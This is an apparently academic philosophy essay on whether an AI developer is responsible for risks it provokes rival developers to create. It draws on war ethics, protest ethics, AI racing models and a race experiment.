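Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, but A did not want a disaster. Blomberg concentrates on intended harm because he thinks it gives his thesis the strongest intuitive support. He offers only a suggestion about recklessness and negligence. He finds it plausible that someone who carelessly brings about another person's wrongdoing is responsible for it but not fully to blame, just as people can be responsible for their own later wrongdoing if they carelessly brought it about.

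A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time he hits a pedestrian, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, he would be as guilty as any murderer. On Blomberg's view, the ordinary drunk driver is less to blame than that because he was reckless rather than malicious, and the time between the drinking and the crash is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, A may be less to blame than Stringer because it did not want anyone to die, but A cannot reduce its blame further by pointing to B.

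The responsibility part of the argument extends to A fairly easily. Blomberg adapted his third step from a principle of the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, whose version requires only that the agent foresee the result. A foresaw that B would cut its testing, so A would be responsible for the added danger under Sartorio's version. The blame part is harder to extend, because someone is to blame for a result only if the original act was wrong and showed ill will or indifference. Stringer's true statement was wrong because of his reason for making it.

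We can see the difficulty by changing *Testimony*. Suppose Stringer has nothing against Mouzone and tells Omar the truth because he thinks Omar has a right to know how the person he loved died. He still expects, with a probability of 0.8, that Omar will kill. It is no longer obvious what Stringer should do. He might warn Mouzone first, go to the police, or wait until Omar has calmed down. If these steps would be easy and he takes none of them, he looks indifferent to Mouzone's life, and we can blame him for that. If he has tried everything else and Omar's claim to the truth is strong enough, he may be justified in speaking. A's announcement is much more like this version, so even if Blomberg's argument succeeds completely, we still have to answer the fifth question, about justification, before reaching a verdict against A.

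Blomberg also argues that each person's blame depends on what that person intended or foresaw. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer is not to blame for the brutality. Likewise, if A expected B to cut three months of testing, and B also disabled an alarm that no reasonable engineer would disable, A would not be to blame for the disabled alarm.

### The line and the circle

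Many people will still feel that responsibility fades with distance from the harm. The philosopher Adam Hosein has defended a view like this in the ethics of war, where it would help to explain why soldiers may not kill the civilians who make an enemy's weapons. On his view, each free agent who comes between a person and a harm reduces that person's responsibility for it, though an agent acting under heavy pressure reduces it less. He accepts that someone who lends a gun to a would-be murderer may be killed in self-defence, since only one person comes between the lender and the death. It might not be permissible to kill someone near the start of a long chain of suppliers.

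The philosopher Helen Frowe answers with two cases. In *Fuel*, ten people find a tiny fire in a house and decide to make it bigger. They pass logs along a line, and the last person throws them on the fire. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and will die if the fire grows. In *Circle*, the ten instead stand around the fire and each throws logs on it. On Hosein's view, the person farthest from the fire in the line is less responsible than the one beside it, but becomes as responsible as everyone else when they form a circle. Frowe finds it incredible that the owner's right to defend herself against a particular person could depend on how the ten arrange themselves.

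One could reply that the ten are carrying out a plan together, and that distance matters only when people act separately. This reply is fair, and it limits how much *Fuel* can show about A, which had no plan with B. So Frowe gives another case, *Informant*. Albert realises that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman and plans to tell the Nazi authorities. An official will take down what he says, a superior will order a raid, other men will carry it out, and others will take the woman to the camp where she will be killed. Albert controls none of them and takes no part in the raid, but it is hard to believe that their number makes him less responsible for her death.

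Frowe thinks foreseeability explains most of the feeling that distance matters. A shop assistant who sells a gun that turns up in a robbery years later is less responsible than someone who lends a gun to a robber for the robbery, because the assistant usually had no idea what would happen to the gun, while the lender knew what it was for. Frowe also denies that extra people always make a result less predictable. Four runners passing a baton may be more likely to get it to the finish than one runner covering the whole distance.

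Her argument does not directly apply to A, because she limits it to enabling, or supplying the means for a harm. She considers triggering morally distinct and sets it aside. If A had published its training method and B had used it to build a dangerous model, she would have an answer to A's claim that B stood between A and the harm, but she gives none for the announcement.

But we can build a triggering case of the same kind from *Testimony*. Suppose Stringer tells Omar's sister the truth instead of telling Omar, because he knows she will repeat it, and suppose the probability of Mouzone's death is still 0.8. There are now two free people between Stringer and the killing, yet Stringer hardly seems less to blame than when he told Omar himself. If that is right, responsibility does not decrease with each extra person, even when the first agent only gives others a reason to act. Someone could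 still claim that it falls once, at the first free choice, and then stays the same. But they would need to explain why the first free choice matters so much when the second doesn't matter at all. Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls the belief that intervening agency reduces responsibility "an intuition in search of a foundation".

### What B does to A

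Bazargan-Forward offers a different explanation of why B seems worse than A, one that does not reduce A's responsibility. In one of his cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. The owners can now demand compensation from the worker, which they could not have done if the vandal had left the bulldozer alone. The vandal therefore wrongs the worker as well as the owners, because she uses his mistake for a purpose he rejects and so makes him answerable for the damage.

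In a companion case, the worker forgets to set the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into the same property. The worker is just as careless and just as answerable, but nobody has wronged him. Bazargan-Forward therefore holds that having a free agent in the middle makes the later conduct worse, but leaves open whether it also makes the first agent's conduct better.

The worker can complain about the vandal only because he is himself answerable for the damage. If B's free choice had relieved A of all responsibility for the disaster, B could not have wronged A by making A responsible for it. So A cannot both accuse B of involving it in a catastrophe and claim to have had no part in it.

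It is also unclear whether B wronged A in this way. Bazargan-Forward's principle requires the later agent to *use* the first agent's act for a wrongful purpose. The vandal used the keys, and B would have used A's training method if A had published it, but B only reacted to A's announcement. The explanation therefore fits enabling better than triggering, although Bazargan-Forward means it to cover both.

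A careless enough first agent may also lose the right to complain. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a high-crime neighbourhood. Someone picks up one of the guns and commits a murder with it. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer has wronged the gun owner, but that it would be hypocritical for the owner to say so. If A had known that B would almost certainly botch its release and had taken no precautions, A's complaints about B would seem hypocritical in much the same way.

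### The duty to build first

Before A has a model to announce, it must decide whether to enter the field at all. Suppose A's founders think B is careless and will build a dangerous system if left to itself. They decide they must build their own first, to set a better example or win the customers who would otherwise go to B. They are making the older colleague's argument to George: the work will happen anyway, and it is better if a person with scruples does it.

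This argument depends on B's free choices. If A stayed out, any disaster B caused would result from B's own knowing and reckless decisions. Gewirth wrote his principle to cover inaction as well as action, so if B's choices relieve A of responsibility for what A provokes by entering, they also relieve A of responsibility for what B would do if A stayed out. The supposed duty to build first would then be much weaker.

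A developer who claims a duty to enter but denies responsibility for provoking B has to count B's choices when they favour entry and ignore them otherwise. Some invented figures show how much difference this makes.

| What happens | Risk of disaster from A's model | Risk of disaster from B's model | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| A enters and B becomes more careful | 1% | 5% | about 6% |
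| A enters and B hurries | 1% | 15% | about 16% |

Suppose the founders do not know how B will respond. If they count everything, entering reduces the total danger only if there is at least about a 60% chance that B will become more careful. If they take credit for the fall from 10% to 5% but treat the rise from 10% to 15% as B's responsibility alone, the necessary chance drops to about 20%. They could then enter believing that B would probably hurry, and still think that they were making the world safer.

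If A consistently ignores B's choices, the result is the opposite. A then answers only for its own model, which means a 1% risk if it enters and none if it stays out. It might still have good reasons to enter, such as helping to cure diseases, but it could not count making B less dangerous among them. A partial discount has a similar effect. In the hopeful case, entry adds 1 percentage point of risk from A and removes 5 from B. If A gives risks that run through B less than a fifth of their weight, the 1 point outweighs the 5 and A should stay out, even though entering would cut the total risk from 10% to about 6%.

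The obvious reply is that people may prevent harms for which they would not be responsible. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river need not think the drowning would have been her fault. So A could say that it is not responsible for B's disasters but may still prevent them, and that this permission is all its founders need.

That is true but incomplete. The reason to save the stranger is what he stands to lose, and it exists whether or not anyone would blame the passer-by. But the people B's model might kill have just as much to lose if B is hurrying because of A. If their lives give A a reason to make B less dangerous, they also give A a reason not to make B more dangerous, and B's freedom doesn't cancel either reason.

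A could say that both are optional, so it may help the public by forestalling B but does not have to, and it does not have to avoid provoking B either. This is consistent, but it means the founders can no longer say that they *had* to build. It also makes the risk from A's own model harder to justify. The passer-by may risk her own life to save the stranger, but she needs a much stronger justification if she reaches him by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. A exposes the public to a 1% risk that would not otherwise exist. To justify that risk by the danger from B, A has to give that danger close to its full weight.

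The distinction between doing harm and allowing it does not justify the combination either. Many people think it is worse to contribute to a harm than to fail to prevent one, which would be a reason to treat provocation and staying out differently. But A provokes B by acting, and would merely fail to prevent B's disaster by staying out. If the distinction matters, A should worry more about provoking B than about staying out, which is the opposite of what the founders wanted.

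A developer that promises to protect the public from careless AI companies might instead say that it has taken on a special role. Perhaps it has duties to the public that others don't have, as a lifeguard does to swimmers. But a lifeguard who encourages weak swimmers to race out to sea can hardly defend this by saying that the swimmers chose to go. Taking on the role would make the developer more responsible for what its rivals do in response.

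A better reply is that the founders may have good evidence that B will build its system whatever they do, because B has hired the staff and bought the computers, but no idea whether B will hurry if they enter. They could then reasonably give more weight to the danger they hope to prevent than to the danger they might provoke. This difference in weight rests only on probabilities, though, and better information about B could reverse it.

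None of this proves Gewirth's principle false. A developer could accept both halves of the principle and admit that it builds AI systems because people will pay for them, without claiming to protect anyone from B or accepting responsibility for what B does next. To refute that developer, critics would need Blomberg's argument or something like it.

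## Wars and protests that foreseeably provoke the other side

If Gewirth were right, a government deciding whether to go to war could ignore every atrocity that its enemy would freely commit in response. In 1999 NATO was preparing to bomb Serbia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, later wrote that he had warned the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians if NATO bombed, and that NATO could not prevent it. NATO bombed anyway, and Serb forces stepped up their efforts to rid Kosovo of Albanians.

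Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, discusses this case together with the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq. (Bazargan is Bazargan-Forward's earlier surname.) After the invasion, insurgents deliberately killed thousands of Iraqi civilians, partly to expose the weakness of the occupying forces and partly to frighten anyone who might cooperate with them. They would very probably not have killed these civilians if the United States and its allies had not invaded.

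The invaders and NATO did not want these deaths, just as A does not want a disaster. They mostly gave the killers a motive rather than a weapon, so these are largely cases of triggering, which Frowe set aside. Bazargan calls such deaths "collaterally enabled", using "enabled" to cover triggering too.

### Three ways to count provoked deaths

In the ethics of war, *proportionality* requires that the good a side achieves by fighting be worth the harm for which that side is responsible. Bazargan distinguishes three views about how to count deaths that one side provokes the other to cause. On these views, the deaths count for nothing, in full, or for less because they depend on somebody else's free choice.

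Giving no weight to the harms one provokes others to do has absurd results. Bazargan imagines that someone can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that leads others to kill a million. Anyone who does harm for a good end must choose the least harmful means. If the million deaths count for nothing, provoking them is the least harmful means, so the view would require provoking them rather than killing the one.

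Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, adds that this view would make the proportionality test rule out almost nothing. When one side has a just cause, the other side is wrong to resist, so every death in the war would be the enemy's responsibility. On this view, NATO could have challenged the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that a nuclear war would follow, and nobody could have objected that the response was disproportionate.

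In *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, McMahan tentatively supports counting provoked deaths in full. His argument involves an army choosing between two plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first plan will kill 10 innocent people as a side effect, while the second does no direct harm but is certain to provoke the enemy to kill 12. If provoked deaths count for half, the 12 count as 6, so the army ought to choose the second plan even though more people will die. McMahan thinks it should choose the first, because fewer people will die.

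An army that gives these deaths full weight can still discount them in some ordinary ways. It can multiply the number of deaths by the probability that the enemy will respond, as with the 60% chance that B would halve its testing. It can also give less weight to deaths it merely foresees than to deaths it intends. The Iraqi insurgents intended to kill civilians, so even on this view those deaths count more heavily against them than against the invaders.

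The main objection to counting provoked deaths in full is that it gives wicked people too much power. McMahan imagines someone who can kill millions by pressing a button and will press it whenever anyone opposes him. If those deaths count in full, nobody is permitted to resist anything he does. McMahan accepts this as unavoidable, because only a view that gives provoked deaths no weight rules out such blackmail. Discounting the deaths just raises the number of people the blackmailer has to threaten. McMahan adds that defying a blackmailer may deter the next one, and that this benefit should count too.

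A has a milder version of this complaint. If A must give full weight to whatever B does in response, A may launch less the more reckless B is, even though B has not threatened anybody. McMahan's other suggestion, to build legal and political institutions that limit the power of evil people, seems more useful here than a discount. A rule that forced B to finish its tests would remove both the danger and the limit that B's recklessness places on A.

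Bazargan raises a different objection. The philosopher David Rodin has suggested that defeating Nazi Germany might have caused more harm than it averted. If the Allies had to count everything Germany did while fighting them, because they could have avoided it by giving in, their war might have been disproportionate. Bazargan suspects that counting such harm in full would rule out nearly every war as countries now fight them. The objection is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on what would have followed a surrender. As Hurka says, giving in to aggression often encourages more of it, and preventing that is one of the benefits of resisting.

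Hurka prefers a discount, though he grants that full weight may be correct. He finds it hard to believe that the deaths of suicide bombers could make a just war disproportionate, or that civilians who voluntarily surround a military target should count as much as other civilians. But these people chose the danger for themselves, and Bazargan points out that we can discount a suicide bomber's own death for that reason without discounting her victims' deaths.

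Another of Hurka's cases helps A more. In it, our eastern neighbour attacks us, and we know that defending ourselves successfully will show our western neighbour how useful an army can be. That country will then build up its forces, a rival beyond it will do the same, and eventually the two will fight. Hurka doubts that this takes away our right to defend ourselves. The case models a technology race well, because one country's success persuades the others to hurry. But nobody has attacked A, and Hurka says the worry about causing further wars is much more persuasive against outsiders who intervene than against a nation under attack.

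He also describes narrower discounts. One might apply only when the person who makes the later choice is the one it harms. Another might also apply when the later choice changes how much harm the first act does but starts no new harmful process. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, bombing damaged Iraq's water filtration plants, and the Iraqi government could have saved some of the people who later died by repairing the plants faster. Its delay made the bombing deadlier, whereas a Soviet nuclear attack over Czechoslovakia would have been a new harmful process.

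Neither narrow discount would help A, because the public did not choose B's shorter tests and B's faulty model is a new source of harm. A would need a discount for free choices in general, and McMahan's two plans are an argument against one.

### Rebels and rescuers

The philosopher Ned Dobos begins with people who seem to have the strongest claim to ignore how others will react. In his example, a government is murdering and enslaving some of its citizens, who could overthrow it quickly and with few deaths. But their success would lead a foreign dictator to start killing so many of his own people that the rebellion would do more harm than good. Dobos thinks the citizens are still morally permitted to rebel. His only argument is the intuition that morality cannot require people to submit to slaughter because of what somebody abroad will do.

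Dobos suggests that a foreign state that comes to the rebels' rescue may also ignore the dictator's retaliation. The state could stay out without losing much, while the rebels would go on suffering if they did not fight, but he thinks a similar difference does not rule out help in self-defense. If a man may defend himself even though his attacker will kill bystanders in revenge, then presumably he may also hire a bodyguard or accept a stranger's help, although neither helper would lose anything by standing aside.

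A more promising argument is that rebels have special duties to their own people, while a rescuer owes the same to everybody and so cannot favour the people it rescues over the dictator's victims. Dobos thinks this is right in some cases but fails where the rescuer also has a special duty to the people it rescues, perhaps because it once armed the government that is killing them. He concludes that nobody has yet given a good reason for always holding rescuers to a stricter standard than rebels.

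A company, A, that joins the field to protect the public from careless developers differs from the bodyguard in two ways. The bodyguard has a client who wants his help, whereas nobody hired A. More importantly, Dobos considers only reactions that harm outsiders, and sets aside cases in which the reaction harms the people the rescue is supposed to benefit. With AI, the people A wants to protect and the people B endangers are the same, namely everybody. If A's entry leaves them in more danger, A cannot defend it by saying that it may favour the people it is rescuing.

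### The occupier's duty

Dobos accepts that a police officer, unlike a bodyguard, might not be permitted to defend one person at the expense of others, because the police owe protection to everyone. Bazargan builds his view on a similar idea. He is sympathetic to the discount but thinks it disappears when the first agent has a special duty to prevent the kind of harm that agent provokes.

In Bazargan's example, the police cannot catch a serial killer, but they have caught his former associate, who has murdered far fewer people and hates him. If they arm and release her, she will very probably find and kill him. She would then be the only killer at large, and fewer people would die. Bazargan thinks no police force may do this. His objection rests on the duty of the police, not on a general rule against enabling killings. The police exist to prevent murders, and releasing the associate would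 do the opposite of what their duty requires. Any murder she commits must therefore count at least as much as one that the police caused themselves as a side effect.

An army that occupies a country is in much the same position, because it is the political authority there whether or not the inhabitants recognise it. It therefore has to protect them from at least the gravest crimes. Bazargan argues that soldiers' lack of police training limits what they have to do, perhaps to armed patrols, but does not weaken the duty. The illegitimacy of the army's authority does not weaken it either. If it did, a tyrant could owe his subjects less protection than an elected government does.

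The army might also say that it is doing everything it can to stop the insurgents. Bazargan answers that if the army could foresee before invading that it would provoke attacks it could not prevent, it knowingly put itself in a position where it would fail in its duty. Bazargan adds that the army may still be able to stop the attacks by leaving. The invasion could still be justified if it prevents something so much worse that the provoked deaths are worth accepting, but the army has to count those deaths in full.

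Bazargan therefore treats bombing and occupation differently. The invaders of Iraq had to give full weight to the deaths of civilians whom insurgents killed during the occupation. A country that only bombs has not become the authority on the ground, so the discount still applies. By this reasoning, NATO could have applied it in Kosovo.

This awkwardly implies that if an air force destroys a country's police stations and flies home, the murders that follow count less against it than they would against an army that stayed and tried to keep order. The victims lose just as much either way. Bazargan could answer that those who take on a responsibility often have more to answer for than those who avoid it. That is true, but it also gives governments a reason not to take on the responsibility.

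### Provoking someone and being a provocateur

Protest movements face the same problem on a smaller scale, and often the protesters themselves get hurt. In *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence*, Kaplan considers a march against a colonial government that unjustly denies people access to something they need. The organisers expect the police to block the road, and they tell the marchers not to disperse or fight back, even if the police beat them. The organisers foresee the beatings but do not intend them.

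Michael Gross, who writes about the ethics of insurgency, would say that the marchers provoke the violence because they reasonably foresee it. Kaplan objects that, by this test, a student provokes a beating by going to school after a bully has threatened her. He relies on the distinction in Ferzan's *Provocateurs* (2013) between an act that provokes someone and a person who is a *provocateur*.

In Ferzan's example, Ed sleeps with Sally without knowing that she is married, and her husband Stan finds them and shoots Ed. Ed's act provoked Stan, in that it made him angry enough to shoot, but Ed was not a provocateur, because he had no idea he might provoke anyone. A provocateur must *knowingly* create an *unjustified* risk of a violent response. The student knows the risk she is taking, but she is entitled to go to school, so she is not a provocateur either.

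Kaplan applies this to the march. If the injustice is serious enough and the likely gains outweigh the likely injuries, the risk is justified. The marchers are still partly responsible for the risk, since they knowingly helped to create it, but they did nothing wrong and are not to blame for it or for the injuries. The police could have arrested them without beating them, or waited.

On Kaplan's account, marchers become provocateurs if their grievance is too small to justify the danger, or if the harm they risk is out of proportion to what the protest is likely to achieve. They then share the blame for the violence, though the police who chose to attack deserve more of it.

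Ferzan adds a condition about standing. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character walks around New York looking vulnerable so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. He is free to walk at night, but Ferzan argues that he acts as a vigilante by taking over a role that belongs to the state. Kaplan thinks this objection does not apply to the marchers because they live under a colonial government and have no well-functioning state to turn to.

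The same conditions suggest that an entrant's act is unjustified if the danger it hopes to reduce is too small, if its rivals' response does more harm than its own work prevents, or if it is taking on a job that belongs to somebody else. A company that enters because it distrusts B's judgement has appointed itself to deal with B, and it needs a reason to think governments could not do this better. The objection about standing is weaker against A than against Bronson, because Bronson went out hoping for an attack and A does not want B to hurry. But the objection gets stronger if A expects B's recklessness to discredit B and help A.

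Kaplan requires organisers to tell marchers the risks and to take only those who agree, so the people in most danger have accepted that danger. Most of the people whom an AI race endangers have not, because they don't know that A is considering entering. The marchers' own willingness to suffer would do little to justify a march if they expected the police to respond by shelling a nearby village.

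Even if A acted wrongly by provoking B, A doesn't necessarily have to keep quiet about B's cut in testing. Ferzan argues that provocateurs lose the right to defend themselves against the attack they provoked, because they started the fight. Kaplan doubts this, because if a man taunts someone who then attacks him, the attacker is still more to blame, and the man may still defend himself. Kaplan concludes that even protesters who taunt the police may publish films of the beating that follows. Bazargan-Forward's worry about hypocrisy isn't a strong reason for A to keep quiet, since people need to know that B's model is dangerous, and A may be in the best position to tell them. A should admit its own part when it tells them.

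### A sum for an entrant

The choice between the three views can decide whether an entrant's plan looks acceptable. Suppose that A is considering whether to enter, and that its founders have somehow arrived at these figures, which are invented:

- A's own model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe.
- A's entry would provoke rivals into adding another 3 points, allowing for the chance that they do not respond.
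- A's own direct work, such as repairing weaknesses in the computer systems that a dangerous model might attack, would remove 2.5 points.

Let *w* be the weight the founders give to provoked risk, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). The total counted against entering is then 1 + 3*w*, and the benefit is 2.5.

| Weight on provoked risk (*w*) | Cost of entry (1 + 3*w*) | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
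| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | Entry passes |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 | Entry passes |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Entry breaks even |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | Entry fails |

The risk to the public is the same in every row. A and its rivals together add 4 points and A removes 2.5, so the risk is 1.5 points higher than if A had stayed out. The founders' choice of *w* changes only how much of that risk they count against themselves. With any weight below 0.5, they can truthfully say that entry passed their test while knowing that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

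The weight matters less if rivals respond weakly. Entry breaks even when *w* = (benefit − A's direct risk) / provoked risk = (2.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. If rivals would add only 1.5 points of risk, the break-even weight is 1, so entry at least breaks even on all three views. If they would add 6, it falls to 0.25. The founders should therefore try to find out how rivals will respond before they debate which view is right. The benefit also has to come from A's own work, because a founder who discounts rivals' bad choices may have to discount their good ones too.

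The sum leaves out whether there is a better alternative. Suppose A could do some of the same protective work without building a model, removing 1 point of risk and provoking nobody. A founder with a *w* of 0.25 would see a net benefit of 0.75 from entering, so entry would pass, but the alternative would be better. If *w* is 1, the gap is much larger, since entering adds 1.5 points of danger and the alternative removes 1.

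It also assumes that all benefits count. Hurka argues that this is wrong for wars. Harm to the world's economy counts against a war, but a government may not justify killing people on the grounds that the war will be good for business. Similarly, it seems that A's profits should not offset a risk of killing strangers, although a model that saves patients' lives might. The founders would also be estimating figures that determine whether they get to build their company, so they should be suspicious of a result that only just passes.

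The most serious omission is the rights of the people exposed to the danger. Even in war, a good overall outcome is not enough to justify an action. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that the traditional theory of just war can forbid a tactic with the best outcome if it targets civilians, and can forbid a war because the wrong authority declared it. A does not target anyone, so the rule about civilians does not apply directly. But a person whom A's model might kill can still object that A exposed her to that danger without asking her, and the fact that A's other work made somebody else safer may not answer her objection.

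If entry lowered the risk to each person, A could at least say that everyone had a reason to accept it. In the example, A cannot say this to the public as a whole, because entry raises the total risk. A discount does not solve this problem, because it changes how much of the danger A has to answer for but not how likely people are to die, which is what those in danger would want to know.

### Whether a promise to protect removes the discount

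Suppose, though, that A's founders discount provoked risk to a weight of 0.4. The total risk counted against entry is then 2.2, and entry passes. But A also tells the public, its employees and its investors that it exists to protect humanity from dangerous AI. If that gives A a duty like the occupier's, provoked risk counts in full, the total rises to 4, and entry fails.

There is a good case that A's claim to be a protector gives it a special duty to prevent the harm its entry provokes. Bazargan says that such a duty can come from something as ordinary as an explicit promise, so A does not need to be a government. A also benefits from the claim if people join or fund it because they believe it. Like the lifeguard, A can hardly claim the role of protector and then drop it when we assess what its entry provokes. A's inability to restrain B would not excuse it, because A, like the army that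 foresees an insurgency, knew before entering that it would provoke a danger it could not control.

One argument against this is that the occupier governs the territory and can send out patrols, while A has no authority over B and has not replaced any police force. That makes A more like the country that bombs from the air and keeps its discount. A statement that a company "exists to protect humanity" may also be too vague to be a promise. If a man says at a party that he cares about his neighbours' safety, they cannot accuse him of breaking his word when a burglar gets in. Treating such statements as promises would also reward companies for caring less, or for saying less, because a company that made no such claim could enter in the same way and keep the discount.

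Whether A has a special duty depends largely on what A said and what others did because of it. A vague slogan probably creates no such duty. But suppose A told a government that A would keep the race under control, and the government therefore put off regulating AI. A would have helped to remove a protection that people might otherwise have had, as an invading army does when it destroys the local police. A would still have no authority over B, but it could decide when to launch and what to boast about. It would be hard to see why A's responsibility for the dangers it provoked through those decisions should be reduced at all.

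## Racing models and experiments: how rivals respond to an entrant

The calculations for A's founders used invented figures, especially for how much danger A's entry would provoke. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of races and experiments in which people are paid to play one. Their results bear on whether A could foresee B's acceleration. Whether B chose freely is a separate question, though people often treat predictable responses as unfree.

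### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

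Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds first, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team would lose even if the rival's AI worked perfectly, so it doesn't include the fear that a rival's AI will be dangerous.

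Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. The larger *µ* is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

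*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

An extra team adds danger because it lowers each team's chance of winning, which is 1/*n* with *n* teams. Each team then has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams give *en* = 2, so both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. If a third team enters, *en* rises to 3, all three teams cut their safety to 2/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 1/3. The entrant wins one race in three, so its own AI accounts for about 11 of the 33 percentage points. The other 22 come from the two teams that took full precautions before it entered. If the entrant counted only the danger from its own AI, it would miss two-thirds of the danger its entry creates.

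Knowing more makes the teams in this example take more risk. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams cut the most. As long as *µ* is no larger than *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

If everybody knows everybody's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team: *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. A narrow lead therefore produces a careless winner. When *µ* is at least *e*, the chance of disaster is

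1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ)

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

B presumably knew its own capability before A's announcement, so the announcement moves the race from the third column towards the fourth. With two teams, that raises the risk from 33% to 42%, an increase due entirely to triggering.

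Neither result holds for every setting. If *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, the risk is 67% when two teams know each other's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

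The model also leaves out much of what A's founders would say in their own defence. In the model, every team has the same enmity and responds to the same incentives, so no team can be more careful than its rivals on principle. Teams cannot make agreements, no government regulates them, and they care about a disaster only as much as it hurts them. Because of these omissions, the model's percentages are not forecasts, though it still gives A a reason to expect its rivals to respond.

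### What later models change

Later models mostly support the result about extra teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the more firms compete, the more of those resources go to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that extra labs generally make each lab race harder. In one version of the model, each lab can slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. All these models assume a large prize for finishing first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

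*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) further qualifies the result about information. It models two firms that can each stop development permanently. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens. So although news of a rival's lead may make a firm hurry, proof that the rival has stopped may make the firm stop too.

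These models also give some support to founders who hope to make B more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution, according to an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partially, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The commitment also has to be credible, and a government project with no need to win customers could make such a commitment more easily than a company that has promised its investors a return.

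*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if current practices continued. A could therefore hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger, but these are opinions about the whole industry, and A can't learn from them what B will do.

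### An experiment with 340 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival when their own money is at stake. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

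| Choices in a round | Payment to each player |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 unit each |
| Both Unsafe | 2 units each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 to the Safe player, 2.4 to the Unsafe player |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest received another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

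Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group.

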